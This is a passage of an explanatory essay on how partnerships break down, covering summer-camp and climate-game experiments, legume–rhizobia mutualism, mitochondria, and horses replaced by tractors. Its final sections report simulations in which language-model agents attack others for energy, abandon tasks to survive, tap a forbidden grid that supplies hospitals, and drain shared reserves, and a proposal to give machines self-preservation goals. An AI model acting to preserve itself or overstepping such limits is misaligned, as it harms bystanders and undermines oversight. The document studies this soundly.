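The psychologist Gina Perry raised a more serious objection in *The Lost Boys* (2018), for which she searched Sherif's archives and interviewed men who had attended his camps as boys. She describes a camp Sherif had run a year earlier at Middle Grove, New York, where the boys made friends in their first days together before the staff divided them. The staff then damaged boys' belongings and let each group suspect the other, but the boys refused to turn on each other and began to suspect the adults. Sherif had planned to reconcile the groups by starting a forest fire for them to fight, but he abandoned the experiment before reaching that stage.

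At Robbers Cave, Sherif kept the groups apart from the start so that no friendships could form between them. Perry argues that the staff also encouraged hostility and steered events towards the result Sherif expected. If she is right, the camp shows what adults can get boys to do under carefully chosen conditions, but it is much weaker evidence of how groups behave when left to themselves.

At the abandoned Middle Grove camp, competing for prizes gave the boys a reason to turn on each other, but the friendships they had formed in the first few days seem to have been stronger. We would expect this if a disposition can outlast the incentive that produced it. The boys also distrusted the staff, though, so their friendships may not have been the only reason they stayed on good terms.

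### Paying to prevent a shared loss

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and his colleagues studied groups facing a common loss in a more controlled setting, using an experiment meant to resemble the effort to prevent dangerous climate change. They put 180 students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. The students could see what the others had paid but could not talk to each other, and nobody got their payments back.

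If a group's fund reached €120, its members kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability the experimenters had announced in advance. This probability was 90 per cent for ten groups, 50 per cent for another ten and 10 per cent for the rest.

A student who paid a fair share of €2 a round would have €20 left if the group succeeded. If nobody paid anything, each student would keep, on average, €40 multiplied by the chance of escaping the loss.

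| Probability of loss if the group missed the target | Average left to each if nobody paid | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 per cent risk, the students had good reason not to pay, since they could expect to keep more that way. At 50 per cent, paying and not paying were worth the same on average. The group clearly gained by reaching the target only at 90 per cent, and even then half the groups failed, although several came close.

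The students depended on each other, because no one could pay more than €40 and the target was €120. But each student also gained if others paid instead. If the other five paid €24 each, the sixth could pay nothing and keep all €40.

This experiment gives better evidence of cause than the summer camp does, because the experimenters varied only the danger and kept the target and rules the same. The students paid more when the danger was greater, so common exposure can produce cooperation when people can prevent the loss only by acting together. But the danger had to be very great, and even then it wasn't enough for half the groups. Partners who could talk, make binding agreements or punish those who didn't pay might have done better.

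### Feeling that fates are shared

The COVID-19 pandemic exposed nearly everyone to the same disease but, unlike with a blocked water tap, people who helped each other could also infect each other. Guevara Beltran, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 1,006 people, most of them in Europe, at 14 points between March and August 2020.

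They measured perceived shared fate by asking how strongly people agreed that "My neighborhood and I rise and fall together", and emotional shared fate by asking whether people felt good when their neighbourhood succeeded. They asked the same questions about all of humanity. To measure willingness to help, they asked whether people would take in a neighbour for a week while the neighbour's home was uninhabitable, and whether they would do the same for a foreigner. They also asked whether helping such people was the right thing to do.

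Agreement with all four statements about helping fell slightly over the six months, while three of the four measures of shared fate rose slightly. A growing sense of shared fate did not keep people as willing to help as before. Infection may be part of the reason, because willingness to take someone in fell faster where COVID-19 was more common.

During the crisis, people who generally felt that they shared their neighbours' fate stayed about as willing to take in a neighbour, while those who felt this less became less willing. Guevara Beltran and colleagues found a weaker link when they looked at changes within the same people over time. People were slightly more willing to do so when they felt more shared fate than usual, but these changes in feeling did not explain why willingness declined faster in some people than in others. The first pattern is therefore not clear evidence that a sense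 of shared fate sustained cooperation.

The difference in decline came from lasting differences between people. Someone with a warm temperament or kind neighbours may feel more shared fate and also remain more helpful, without one causing the other. People also reported more shared fate with humanity than with their neighbours but were more willing to help their neighbours, which is hard to explain if shared fate simply makes people more helpful.

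The survey had other weaknesses. Guevara Beltran and colleagues shortened an existing questionnaire by keeping the statements about shared fate that correlated best with answers about helping in the first round, which made it easier to find a link between the two. They did not register their analysis in advance. In one of the August rounds, 38 per cent of the participants did not take part. The survey also recorded what people said they would do, and saying in a survey that you would take in a neighbour requires no sacrifice.

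*Sources of Fitness Interdependence Associated with Shared Fate and Cooperation* reports on the Mayangna, small-scale farmers in Nicaragua, who gave up real money and answered questions about particular partners, including how strongly they felt they shared a partner's fate. The researchers examined ten things that might tie two people's survival and reproduction together. Eight were associated with a stronger sense of shared fate when considered one at a time. When all ten were considered together, only three still were: being related, eating together and working together to get food.

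People who felt more shared fate with a partner cooperated with that partner more in seven areas of life, and were more willing to give up money to buy the partner rice. The sense of shared fate could also statistically account for the link between kinship and cooperation, as we would expect if being related makes people feel that they share a fate, and that feeling makes them help.

But the same pattern could arise if relatives help each other for other reasons and come to feel that their fates are linked because of the help. The cattle simulation shows that helping can link actual fates, since the herds' survival became correlated only when the herders gave each other animals. Eating together is just as hard to interpret, because people may choose to share meals with those they already like and help. To find out which comes first, researchers would have to change how often people eat or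 work together and see whether they then buy each other more rice.

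## Partners that were no longer needed

A Maasai herder who gives away cattle in a good year may need help in a bad one. If a herd could never fail, its owner would lose this reason to give. Researchers in Michigan created a similar situation for clover by supplying it with nitrogen that it would otherwise get from bacteria. Cells that stopped needing mitochondria and farmers who stopped needing horses are two other cases.

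In a 2006 review of how mutualisms break down, the biologists Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms distinguished exploitation, in which a partner becomes a parasite, from abandonment, in which a partner goes back to living on its own. They found that exploitation seemed relatively rare and abandonment more common. A weaker partner can also survive under the stronger one's control, as mitochondria have since most of their genes moved to the cell nucleus.

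### Plants that cut off poor suppliers

Clover, peas, soybeans and other legumes get nitrogen from soil bacteria called rhizobia. Air is mostly nitrogen, but plants can't use it as a gas. Rhizobia enter a root, which grows a small lump called a nodule around them. There they fix nitrogen, meaning they turn nitrogen gas into ammonium, and the plant feeds them carbon.

Fixing nitrogen takes energy, so a strain that left the work to others on the same roots could spread, like the bacteria that make no siderophores. In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (2003), Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues tested whether soybeans prevent this. They took a strain that normally fixes nitrogen and replaced the air around the roots with argon and oxygen. According to UC Davis' *Cooperation is a No-brainer for Symbiotic Bacteria*, this cut nitrogen fixing to 1 per cent of normal.

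The team did this to whole plants, to one half of a divided root system, and to single nodules. Bacteria that could not fix nitrogen reproduced only about half as much. The plant seemed to give their nodules less oxygen. This meets the strict definition of a sanction because it reduces the poor supplier's reproduction.

If a sanction halves reproduction, a strain that fixes nothing can spread only if it would otherwise multiply more than twice as fast as its rivals. But bacteria in argon aren't quite like real cheats. Their nitrogen-fixing enzyme keeps using energy to make hydrogen instead of fixing nitrogen, so they lose the plant's support without saving that energy. A strain that had stopped making the enzyme would save it, so its reproduction might fall by less than half.

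Sanctions also miss some targets. In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) found that peas sanction whole nodules rather than single cells. They ran the experiment because a poor strain might escape by sharing a nodule with a good one.

### Decades of fertiliser

At the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan, six fields each contain a pair of plots five metres square. Since the late 1980s, researchers have spread ammonium nitrate on one plot of each pair and left the other unfertilised. *Contemporary evolution rivals the effects of rhizobium presence* (Lau, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives the dose as 12.3 grams of nitrogen per square metre. Clover became scarcer in the fertilised plots as other plants took over.

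After about 20 years, Dylan Weese and colleagues grew clover seedlings in soil from all twelve plots and isolated rhizobia from the nodules. They tested 63 strains, 28 from fertilised plots and 35 from unfertilised ones, by giving them one at a time to three species of clover in a greenhouse, so any difference in growth came from the bacteria, not the field soil. The University of Illinois' *Long-term nitrogen fertilizer use disrupts plant-microbe mutualisms* reports that plants with bacteria from the fertilised plots grew 17 to 30 per cent less, depending on the species, and contained less chlorophyll. Weese published the result in 2015.

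The same families of rhizobia lived in both kinds of plot, so one family had not simply replaced another. *Decoupled genomic elements and the evolution of partner quality in nitrogen‐fixing rhizobia* (Gordon, Klinger and colleagues, 2016) traced much of the variation in quality to *nifD*, a gene that codes for part of the nitrogen-fixing enzyme. The gene sits on a plasmid, a separate piece of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other.

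Clover might still grow better with worse bacterial partners than with none, so those partners are not necessarily parasites. Lau and colleagues planted 180 large pots with ten species, including clovers and grasses, and added bacteria from fertilised plots, bacteria from unfertilised plots, or no bacteria. Compared with pots given bacteria from unfertilised plots, those given bacteria from fertilised plots had about 10 per cent less ammonium in the soil, and those given no bacteria had 25 per cent less. The difference between the pots given bacteria from fertilised plots and those given none could have been due to chance.

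In 2022 some of the same researchers returned to the plots, by then fertilised for 33 years. They grew clover seedlings without fertiliser and gave them small amounts of soil mixed with water instead of single strains. *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown* (Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that seedlings given soil from fertilised plots grew 55 per cent less above ground.

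Whole soil does more damage than single strains because it also affects how often a seedling meets a partner. Clover's usual partner was about a third as common in the fertilised soil, and some seedlings formed no nodules. In the nodules that did form, a gene that marks a poor type of plasmid was more than 28 times as common.

Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half of the lost growth to rarer bacteria and half to worse ones. In their statistical model, the two effects were 0.44 and 0.25 on a common scale, but these estimates are imprecise enough that the true effects could be equal. There is also some doubt about the effect of worse bacteria, since chance alone would produce one that large about 7 per cent of the time. Weese's test of single strains is the better evidence that the bacteria themselves got worse.

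### Why the bacteria got worse

There is little evidence for the obvious explanation, that a plant with free nitrogen stops punishing bacteria that supply little of it. *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* describes an earlier experiment in which nitrate shrank soybean nodules and reduced bacterial reproduction in good and poor nodules by the same proportion. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* reports that heavy fertiliser changed the nodules of barrel clover in ways that resemble sanctions. These plants seem to cut back on all their bacteria rather than become more lenient towards poor suppliers.

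That could still favour poor partners, because rhizobia also multiply in the soil. Suppose a good strain leaves 100 descendants in the soil and 100 in nodules. A poor strain saves energy, so it leaves 110 in the soil, but it leaves only 50 in nodules. Suppose also that fertiliser cuts the yield of every nodule to 40 per cent of what it was, and that a shortage of clover cuts the number of bacteria that get into a nodule to a quarter.

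| Conditions | Good strain | Poor strain |
|---|---|---|
| No fertiliser, plenty of clover | 200 | 160 |
| Fertiliser only | 140 | 130 |
| Scarce clover only | 125 | 122.5 |
| Fertiliser and scarce clover | 110 | 115 |

The good strain always does twice as well in a nodule, but it loses once nodules contribute little enough to the total. Reversing the outcome in this example requires both changes.

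In *Cooperation Under Changing Conditions*, Caple (2025) found a similar pattern in real soil. Caple considered nitrogen, shade and a shortage of hosts the likely causes. Fertilised grasses crowd out the clover and grow tall enough to shade it, which leaves it with less carbon to give. Caple let soil microbes evolve in a greenhouse under each condition alone and in every combination. No single condition made them much worse partners, but any two together did.

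Bedwell and colleagues add that other soil bacteria may outcompete clover's usual partner for reasons that have little to do with nodules. Some studies have found no decline. Schmidt, Weese and Lau, for example, found that different ways of managing crops had little effect on rhizobia, although the management methods also changed the soil in other ways. The Michigan results all come from the same six pairs of plots, so they show that long-term fertilising can degrade the partnership but not how often it does.

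Caple also tried to reverse the decline by letting microbes from the fertilised plots evolve in a greenhouse with little nitrogen, where the plants would need them again. The microbes did not become more helpful, perhaps because the experiment ran for too few generations or because too few good strains were left.

Landry forecasts that the party that becomes independent will be the dangerous one. In Michigan, the clover gained another source of nitrogen, and its bacteria became less useful to it. The clover then did badly when researchers grew it without fertiliser. A party that temporarily stops needing its partner can therefore lose help that it will want later.

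### Finding a substitute before leaving

Most land plants also trade with the mycorrhizal fungi that supply phosphorus. In *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018) used the family tree of 3,736 seed plants to estimate how often plants have permanently abandoned these fungi. They found about 25 cases in more than 350 million years. The estimate barely changed when they assumed a quarter of the records were wrong.

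The losses lasted only where plants had another way to get nutrients. Some had switched to other fungi or to nitrogen-fixing bacteria. Others trapped insects, took nutrients from other plants, or grew dense clusters of fine roots. Some plants have neither the old fungi nor a substitute, but all of their lineages arose within the past 30 million years. The substitute sometimes came first and made the fungus redundant. In other cases, the plant lost the fungus first and survived by quickly evolving a substitute.

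Mitochondria show how long a partner can remain when it has only one job left. Many single-celled organisms that live without oxygen keep shrunken mitochondria that they no longer use to release energy from food. The only things biologists had found all of these remnants making were iron–sulphur clusters, small groups of atoms that many proteins need to function.

In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported that *Monocercomonoides*, which lives in the guts of animals, has no mitochondria. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, the team's own summary, explains that nobody had seen one in it under an electron microscope, but that researchers had overlooked remnants of mitochondria before. The team therefore searched the organism's genome for the proteins a mitochondrion would need and found none. About 1.5 per cent of that genome sequence consisted of unknown letters, so Treitli,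 Peña-Diaz and colleagues later produced a much more complete one, reported in *High quality genome assembly of the amitochondriate eukaryote Monocercomonoides exilis* (2021).

*Monocercomonoides* builds its iron–sulphur clusters with a different set of proteins, called SUF, whose genes probably came from bacteria. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* argues that the organism's lineage acquired SUF before losing the mitochondrion, because the organism's closest relative has both. *On the Origin of Iron/Sulfur Cluster Biosynthesis in Eukaryotes* lists six more related species with SUF genes.

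The relative that has both shows that a cell does not always drop a partner as soon as it can. Its mitochondrial remnant may do some other useful work, or the lineage may not yet have lost it. *Monocercomonoides* did lose its mitochondria completely, and they died out because mitochondria can no longer live on their own.

Breakdowns seem to be rare among bacteria too. *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis* (2011) inferred 72 changes in way of life across a family tree of 350 bacteria. Only two led away from mutualism, one to parasitism and one to independence. Of 14 partnerships examined more closely, four showed signs of breakdown, and in each case bacteria that already spent much of their lives outside a host had gone back to living without one. *The evolution of mutualistic dependence* (2020) likewise found evidence that partners return to independence more often when they depend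 on each other less.

These figures probably miss some failures, because the tree includes few species from most groups and a lineage that turned parasitic may have no surviving species to count. Partners can also separate for reasons other than no longer needing each other. *Partner abundance controls mutualism stability*, a study of plants that house ants, suggests that partners without a specialised bond often separate because one of them becomes scarce.

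### Horses and tractors

American farmers bred horses and mules for work and fed and sheltered them in return. Their number on farms passed 26 million during the First World War. In the cities, electric trams and then motor vehicles were already replacing horses. Government counts show that tractors replaced the animals on farms over the next four decades.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors on US farms |
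|---|---|---|
| 1920 | about 25 million | 0.25 million |
| 1930 | 19 million | 0.9 million |
| 1940 | 14 million | 1.6 million |
| 1950 | 8 million | 3.4 million |
| 1960 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Early tractors could plough but were too clumsy to weed between rows of maize or cotton, so many farmers who bought one also kept a team of draught animals. In 1924 International Harvester began selling the Farmall, a tractor that could do both jobs. Mules lasted longest on the small cotton farms of the South, where farmers were least able to afford a tractor. Farmers kept draught animals as long as the animals had one job that nothing else did as well, just as cells kept the shrunken mitochondria.

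Horses could pull as well as before, but they still needed feed. At the peak, farmers grew feed for horses and mules on around 90 million acres, about a quarter of harvested cropland and roughly three acres per animal. By 1960 they used less than 5 million acres for this, and the land they no longer needed for it could grow food for people or feed for animals that farmers sold. Yen's argument about land applies here. A horse could still do useful work in 1950, but that work was often worth less than the crops that could have been grown in place of its feed.

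The horse population fell by about 5 per cent a year from its peak to 1960. If a horse worked for 15 years, farmers would have needed to replace about 7 per cent of their horses each year, so breeding fewer foals could have caused most of the decline. Farmers also sent many horses to slaughter, and some of the meat went into dog food. Breeds developed for heavy work nearly vanished. In 1954 American owners registered only 85 new Percherons, once the country's most popular draught horse.

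The American Horse Council, an industry group, estimated in 2023 that the United States had about 6.6 million horses. People keep most of them for riding, showing or racing. Some ranchers still use horses to work cattle, and many Amish farmers plough with them because their communities restrict the use of tractors. These horses live under the control of their owners, who castrate most of the males and decide which horses breed.

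People have also protected horses they no longer needed for work. In 1971, after a campaign in which thousands of schoolchildren wrote letters, Congress made it a crime to kill or capture wild horses on federal land without permission. Many ranchers wanted the horses gone because they ate the same grass as cattle. Dogs are a larger exception. Most American dogs no longer hunt, herd or guard, but people still house and feed tens of millions of them.

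People continued to keep dogs and horses out of affection after they no longer needed them for work. That affection supports far more dogs than anyone needs for work, but far fewer horses than farmers once kept, because a horse costs more to feed and takes up more land.

### Where people differ from horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers with farm horses and expected machines to reduce the need for both. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee replied in 2015 that people, unlike horses, can own property and vote. People can also bargain, strike and rebel. Once a farmer had a tractor, a horse had no leverage because it could not withhold anything the farmer needed. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this loss of leverage for people and AI.

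The Scottish Highlands offer a test case in which both sides were human. From the late eighteenth century, landowners found that sheep brought in more money than tenant farmers did, and evicted thousands of families. Landlords and tenants breathed the same air and ate the same kinds of food, but this did not protect the tenants. Few of them had a secure right to the land, and hardly any could vote.

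In 1884 Parliament extended the vote to many of the remaining small tenants, known as crofters. The next year they helped elect several members of Parliament who took their side. In 1886 a new law gave crofters secure tenure and a way to have a fair rent set, even though they had become no more useful to their landlords. The crofters' refusal to pay rent and an earlier royal commission on their complaints also contributed to the change.

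Retired people have fared better. Their former employers no longer need them, yet in rich countries most receive pensions and medical care. They vote in large numbers and have legal claims to what they receive, and younger people love their parents and expect to grow old themselves. Because all these reasons are present at once, nobody can tell how well affection alone would have provided for them. The legal protections also depend on enforcement by courts and officials, who for now are human.

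The bacteria differ from all these cases because no one chose what happened to them. Poor strains spread in the Michigan plots over many generations because they left more descendants. A farmer, by contrast, could decide to keep an old horse after buying a tractor. But a farmer who kept a whole idle team gave up the crops from several acres every year, while a neighbour without horses could sell the crops from the same acreage and perhaps buy more land. Competition between farms would therefore have made it easier for farmers to keep a favourite horse out of affection than to keep all their working horses.

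## Artificial agents with needs, and language models without them

An AI system that no longer needed people might still treat them well if its makers had managed to give it a reason to, just as some farmers kept an old horse out of affection after buying a tractor. Some researchers think machines should have needs of their own, because a machine with needs might come to care about the needs of others. Researchers have tested part of this idea on small artificial agents. They have also run survival simulations with language models, which are programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that learn from huge amounts of text. Language models need chips and electricity to run, but their helpfulness comes from training, not from any need to survive.

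### Turning hunger into a reward

Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps internal variables, such as energy and temperature, within the bounds it needs to survive. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. Homeostatic reinforcement learning combines the two by giving the program a simulated body and rewarding it for bringing that body closer to a target state. Researchers call the distance from the target the agent's drive, *D*. Apart from a scaling constant,

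reward = *D* before the action − *D* after the action.

An agent earns a positive reward for eating when it is hungry and a negative one for letting its energy run down.

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) tested whether such agents would share food. They based the set-up on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one of them could reach it. In the simulation, one agent, the possessor, has food, and its partner can only wait. Each agent's energy is either High or Low, and at every step the possessor either eats or passes food to the partner. An agent at High that doesn't eat has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to Low. If either agent stays at Low for ten steps in a row, the run ends for both.

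Yoshida and Man trained four versions of the possessor. One responded only to its own energy, and another could also observe the partner's energy. In a third version, they coupled the two agents by adding half of the partner's drive to the possessor's:

*D* = *D*(possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(partner).

The fourth version had both the observation and the coupling. The weight of 0.5 is a stake that the programmers wrote into the agent.

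In this world, drive is 0.05 at High and 3.00 at Low. When the possessor is at High and the partner at Low, neither drive changes if the possessor eats the food. If it passes the food, the partner rises to High, but the possessor runs a 10 per cent risk of dropping to Low, which raises its expected drive from 0.05 to 0.35.

| Possessor's action | Its own expected drive afterwards | Partner's drive afterwards | Reward without coupling | Reward with coupling |
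|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.29 | +1.18 |

The possessor loses 0.29 by passing the food and the partner gains 2.94, so under the stake rule any coupling above one tenth is enough to favor passing in this situation. If both agents are at Low, eating reduces the possessor's drive by 2.94, while passing is worth only half as much to it, so it does better to eat first.

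Yoshida and Man trained each version 20 times. Possessors without coupling rarely passed food, and seeing the partner's energy made no difference. With coupling, both agents stayed alive much longer. Coupled possessors that could not see the partner's energy passed food very often, whether the partner needed it or not, while those that could see it passed food more selectively. The results were similar in a corridor where the possessor had to carry the food to its partner, and in an open field where both agents could move.

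The two agents had the same needs in all four versions, so having the same needs did not lead the possessor to help. They also shared a fate, because the partner's starvation ended the run for both, yet uncoupled possessors let the partner starve. This may be because, under the reward formula, an agent that stays at High earns zero at every step, so a long run is worth no more to it than a short one. The partner's death therefore made no difference to the reward the possessor learned from. Natural selection, by contrast, acts against early death, because an animal that dies early leaves fewer offspring.

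In the open field, the agents could also come to need each other, because each had a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of an accident that left it unable to move, after which only its partner could bring it food. Without coupling, they still did not learn to help. But their training discounted future rewards by 1 per cent per step, so help received 500 steps later counted for less than 1 per cent of its value. Agents that gave future rewards more weight might have learned to rescue each other.

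Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, then stopped the possessor from seeing its partner's energy directly. Each agent displayed five numbers that depended on its energy, much as a face can show hunger. The possessor learned to read these numbers by comparing its own display with its own energy, and it could then read its partner's because both displays worked in the same way. In the corridor, coupled possessors that had learned this kept both agents alive for more than 2,000 steps on average, compared with about 350 for uncoupled possessors that could also read the display. Similar bodies made the partner's need easier to recognise but didn't give the possessor a reason to meet it.

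### Removing the coupling

In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) built a simpler agent that does not learn, so that anyone can trace why it helps its partner. The agent predicts how each possible action would change its own internal state and chooses the action with the best result. The partner's hunger affects this choice only by adding to the agent's own distress.

In Sanyal's simplest world, the agent has one item of food. Its energy starts at 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its partner's starts at 0.20. The agent eats the food if the coupling is below about 0.91 and passes it on if the coupling is higher. If it eats, it ends with 0.79 and its partner with 0.19. If it passes the food, it ends with 0.54 and its partner with 0.44. Passing therefore leaves the agent with 0.25 less energy and the partner with 0.25 more. If the agent scored energy directly, it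 would switch at a coupling of 1 under the stake rule. It instead scores several quantities derived from distress, so the 0.91 threshold applies only to this scoring method and these starting values.

Sanyal also placed the agent in a corridor with food at one end and a hungry partner at the other. Without coupling, the agent fetched the food and ate it, even when it could read the partner's energy level. With coupling, it carried the food across and handed it over at the ninth of 18 steps. The agent stopped helping in both worlds when Sanyal disconnected the coupling or fed it a false reading of the partner's energy, but a sham operation that left the coupling intact had no effect.

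Coupling did not always save the partner. When living and moving used little energy, the agent rescued its partner at every coupling strength tested from 0.25 upwards. Under medium and high metabolic loads, which changed both the energy costs and the value of food, it failed at every strength up to 1. Sanyal concludes that coupling can direct an agent towards helping, but that whether the agent succeeds also depends on energy demands and the time available.

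In both sets of experiments, the designers built in the coupling, and no agent developed a stake in its partner from its own hunger. Sanyal points out that without coupling, information about the partner could not affect the agent's score, so observation alone could not have produced help. Yoshida and Man's coupled reward similarly rewards the agent that has the food for feeding its partner. These experiments show that in small worlds, a stake in the partner is enough to produce help, but having the same needs is not.

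Yoshida and Man's results also don't show that an agent must have needs of its own to have a stake in another's. A programmer could reward a machine for reducing a partner's hunger even if the machine never got hungry. In Yoshida and Man's world, the agent holding the food has a reason to keep it only because it gets hungry itself. A machine without hunger would risk nothing by passing the food, so even the smallest coupling to its partner's hunger would be enough to make it share.

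### Language models that can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight language models as agents in a world based on Sugarscape, a well-known simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. The agents could also share energy, reproduce, and kill each other for energy. The prompt, the text that gives a model its instructions and describes its situation, stated that an agent would die when its energy ran out but included no instruction to try to survive.

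In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Standing still used one unit per step. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in half. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. Masumori and Ikegami argue that models pick up survival instincts from human writing. They also say that larger models are more aggressive, but in this test GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

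Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" reduced GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7 per cent but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 50 per cent. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked five times without the sentence and once with it. Chance would produce a difference this large about 8 per cent of the time. The figures are too rough to measure the sentence's effect, but they give little support to the idea of a fixed survival instinct.

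Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch a treasure within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route crossed poison that would soon kill the agent, compliance by GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 100 to 33.3 per cent, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always complied. The agents that turned back may have done so to preserve themselves, or because they expected to die before they could complete the task.

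Prompts can suggest the behaviour that researchers are looking for. Masumori and Ikegami's prompt listed killing among a few possible actions. They saw similar behaviour when they used milder words, but attack was still an option. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) includes a prompt with only two choices, to follow laws and ethics or to "preserve itself to solve the problem". *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) objects that researchers have deliberately removed every ethically acceptable option, or announced an imminent shutdown, to provoke behaviour that would otherwise be rare.

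In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave their agents a way to survive without breaking the rules. Four copies of one model had to last 13 turns, and each used one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden power grid, and the prompt warned that the grid supplied hospitals and homes. In the scarcity condition, all four could survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery. In the other two conditions, every agent started with enough power to survive without taking any.

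The eleven models behaved very differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Gemini 1.5 Flash almost never tapped the grid. The four copies of Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it an average of 31.3 times per run under scarcity, about 60 per cent of their turns, and 19.7 times per run when power was most plentiful. Scarcity made this model's behaviour worse, but need cannot explain the harm it did when it already had enough power. Scarcity significantly changed the behaviour of only five of the eleven models. Hardly any agents gave power to each other.

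Mohammadi and Yavari then gave two of the worst-behaved models simulated guilt and satisfaction. When an agent's guilt score rose high enough after it tapped the grid, the program added a sentence to its prompt describing strong guilt and an impulse to make amends. Under scarcity, Qwen's taps fell to 6.9 per run with this method, but only to 20.8 when the prompt contained the moral and emotional instructions from the start. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two methods gave similar results under scarcity, 8.2 and 8.5 taps. When power was most plentiful, both models did better with the instructions in the prompt from the start. Both methods change what the model reads, so the results show how much its conduct depends on its prompt.

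### Four copies of one model and a shared reserve

These simulations mostly examine whether agents harm someone else. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether agents look after something they all need. Four copies of one model played households that had spare electricity by day and needed more at night. After using their own supply, they together needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per round from a shared reserve. The reserve renewed itself fastest when half full and not at all when empty.

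The team tested three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3) in several conditions, running ten 24-round games per model in each condition. In the main comparison, they changed only how fast the reserve renewed itself. The table shows how far the reserve fell below its most productive level, on average.

| Fastest renewal per round, against a need of 11 kWh | Average shortfall, range across the three models |
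|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0 to 0.5% |
| 10 kWh | 13 to 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39 to 58% |

At the slowest rate of renewal, 29 of the 30 groups practically emptied the reserve. The gap between need and renewal was only 1.83 kWh per round. Leaving aside wear on the reserve, the households could have closed that gap if each had used about 5 per cent less of its nightly 10 kWh. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a shared policy could have sustained the reserve under the same rules.

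Landry's theory would lead us to expect four identical agents that live on one reserve to be close allies. But these agents behaved more like the bacteria that compete for scarce iron, and they harmed themselves too, because nearly all the shortages came in the second half of the game. Selfishness alone doesn't explain this, since the team calculated that even purely self-interested households would preserve the reserve if they gave enough weight to the future.

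The models may have planned poorly, misunderstood how the reserve renews itself, or failed to coordinate. They could not communicate or see what the others had taken. The prompt told each household to maintain its own supply and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone, but it did not ask them to cooperate. More reasoning reduced Gemini's average shortfall from 46 to 10 per cent but did not help the other two models. In GovSim, an earlier simulation, five copies of a model harvest a shared resource each month and then discuss it. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) suggests that groups there may also fail because the agents cannot predict the long-term consequences of their actions.

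### Voting to remove oneself

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents in GovSim's fishery write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round. In the harshest condition, the lake eventually yields only 28 units, enough for four agents. The group can then avoid starvation only by removing someone or drawing on savings.

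Rehm asked eight models to vote in different circumstances on one law that removed a named agent. On some ballots, the named agent was the voter itself. In the harshest condition, 34 per cent of these voters accepted their own removal. That share rose to 91 per cent when Rehm added a note about duty to the community, and fell to 2.5 per cent when the note instead told agents to act in their own interest. The agents' needs and the state of the lake were the same each time.

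The notes made little difference, though, when fish were plentiful and removing an agent would have saved nobody. Material conditions also mattered in the full game. In the harshest condition, only one of 40 groups reached the end without anyone starving. When Rehm gave the groups a treasury of 100 units, 11 of 40 did so, and ten of these kept all five members. The agents still had to pass laws to share out the treasury, but they hardly ever proposed removing anyone.

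Voters were also more willing to pass a law when the ballot did not show whom it would hurt. In a separate test, 8 per cent approved a removal when a preview named the victim, compared with 55 per cent when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. Two thirds of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so the higher approval was not because voters had overlooked it. An agent that seems willing to sacrifice itself for others in one simulation may therefore act very differently when the same choice is presented in another way.

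### Machines with something to lose

In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building machines that can be harmed. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* argues that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its own goal, as living things do. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, such a robot would have to monitor its internal state, and soft robotics could supply the materials for its body. A machine that sensed its own vulnerability should then act to reduce threats to its existence.

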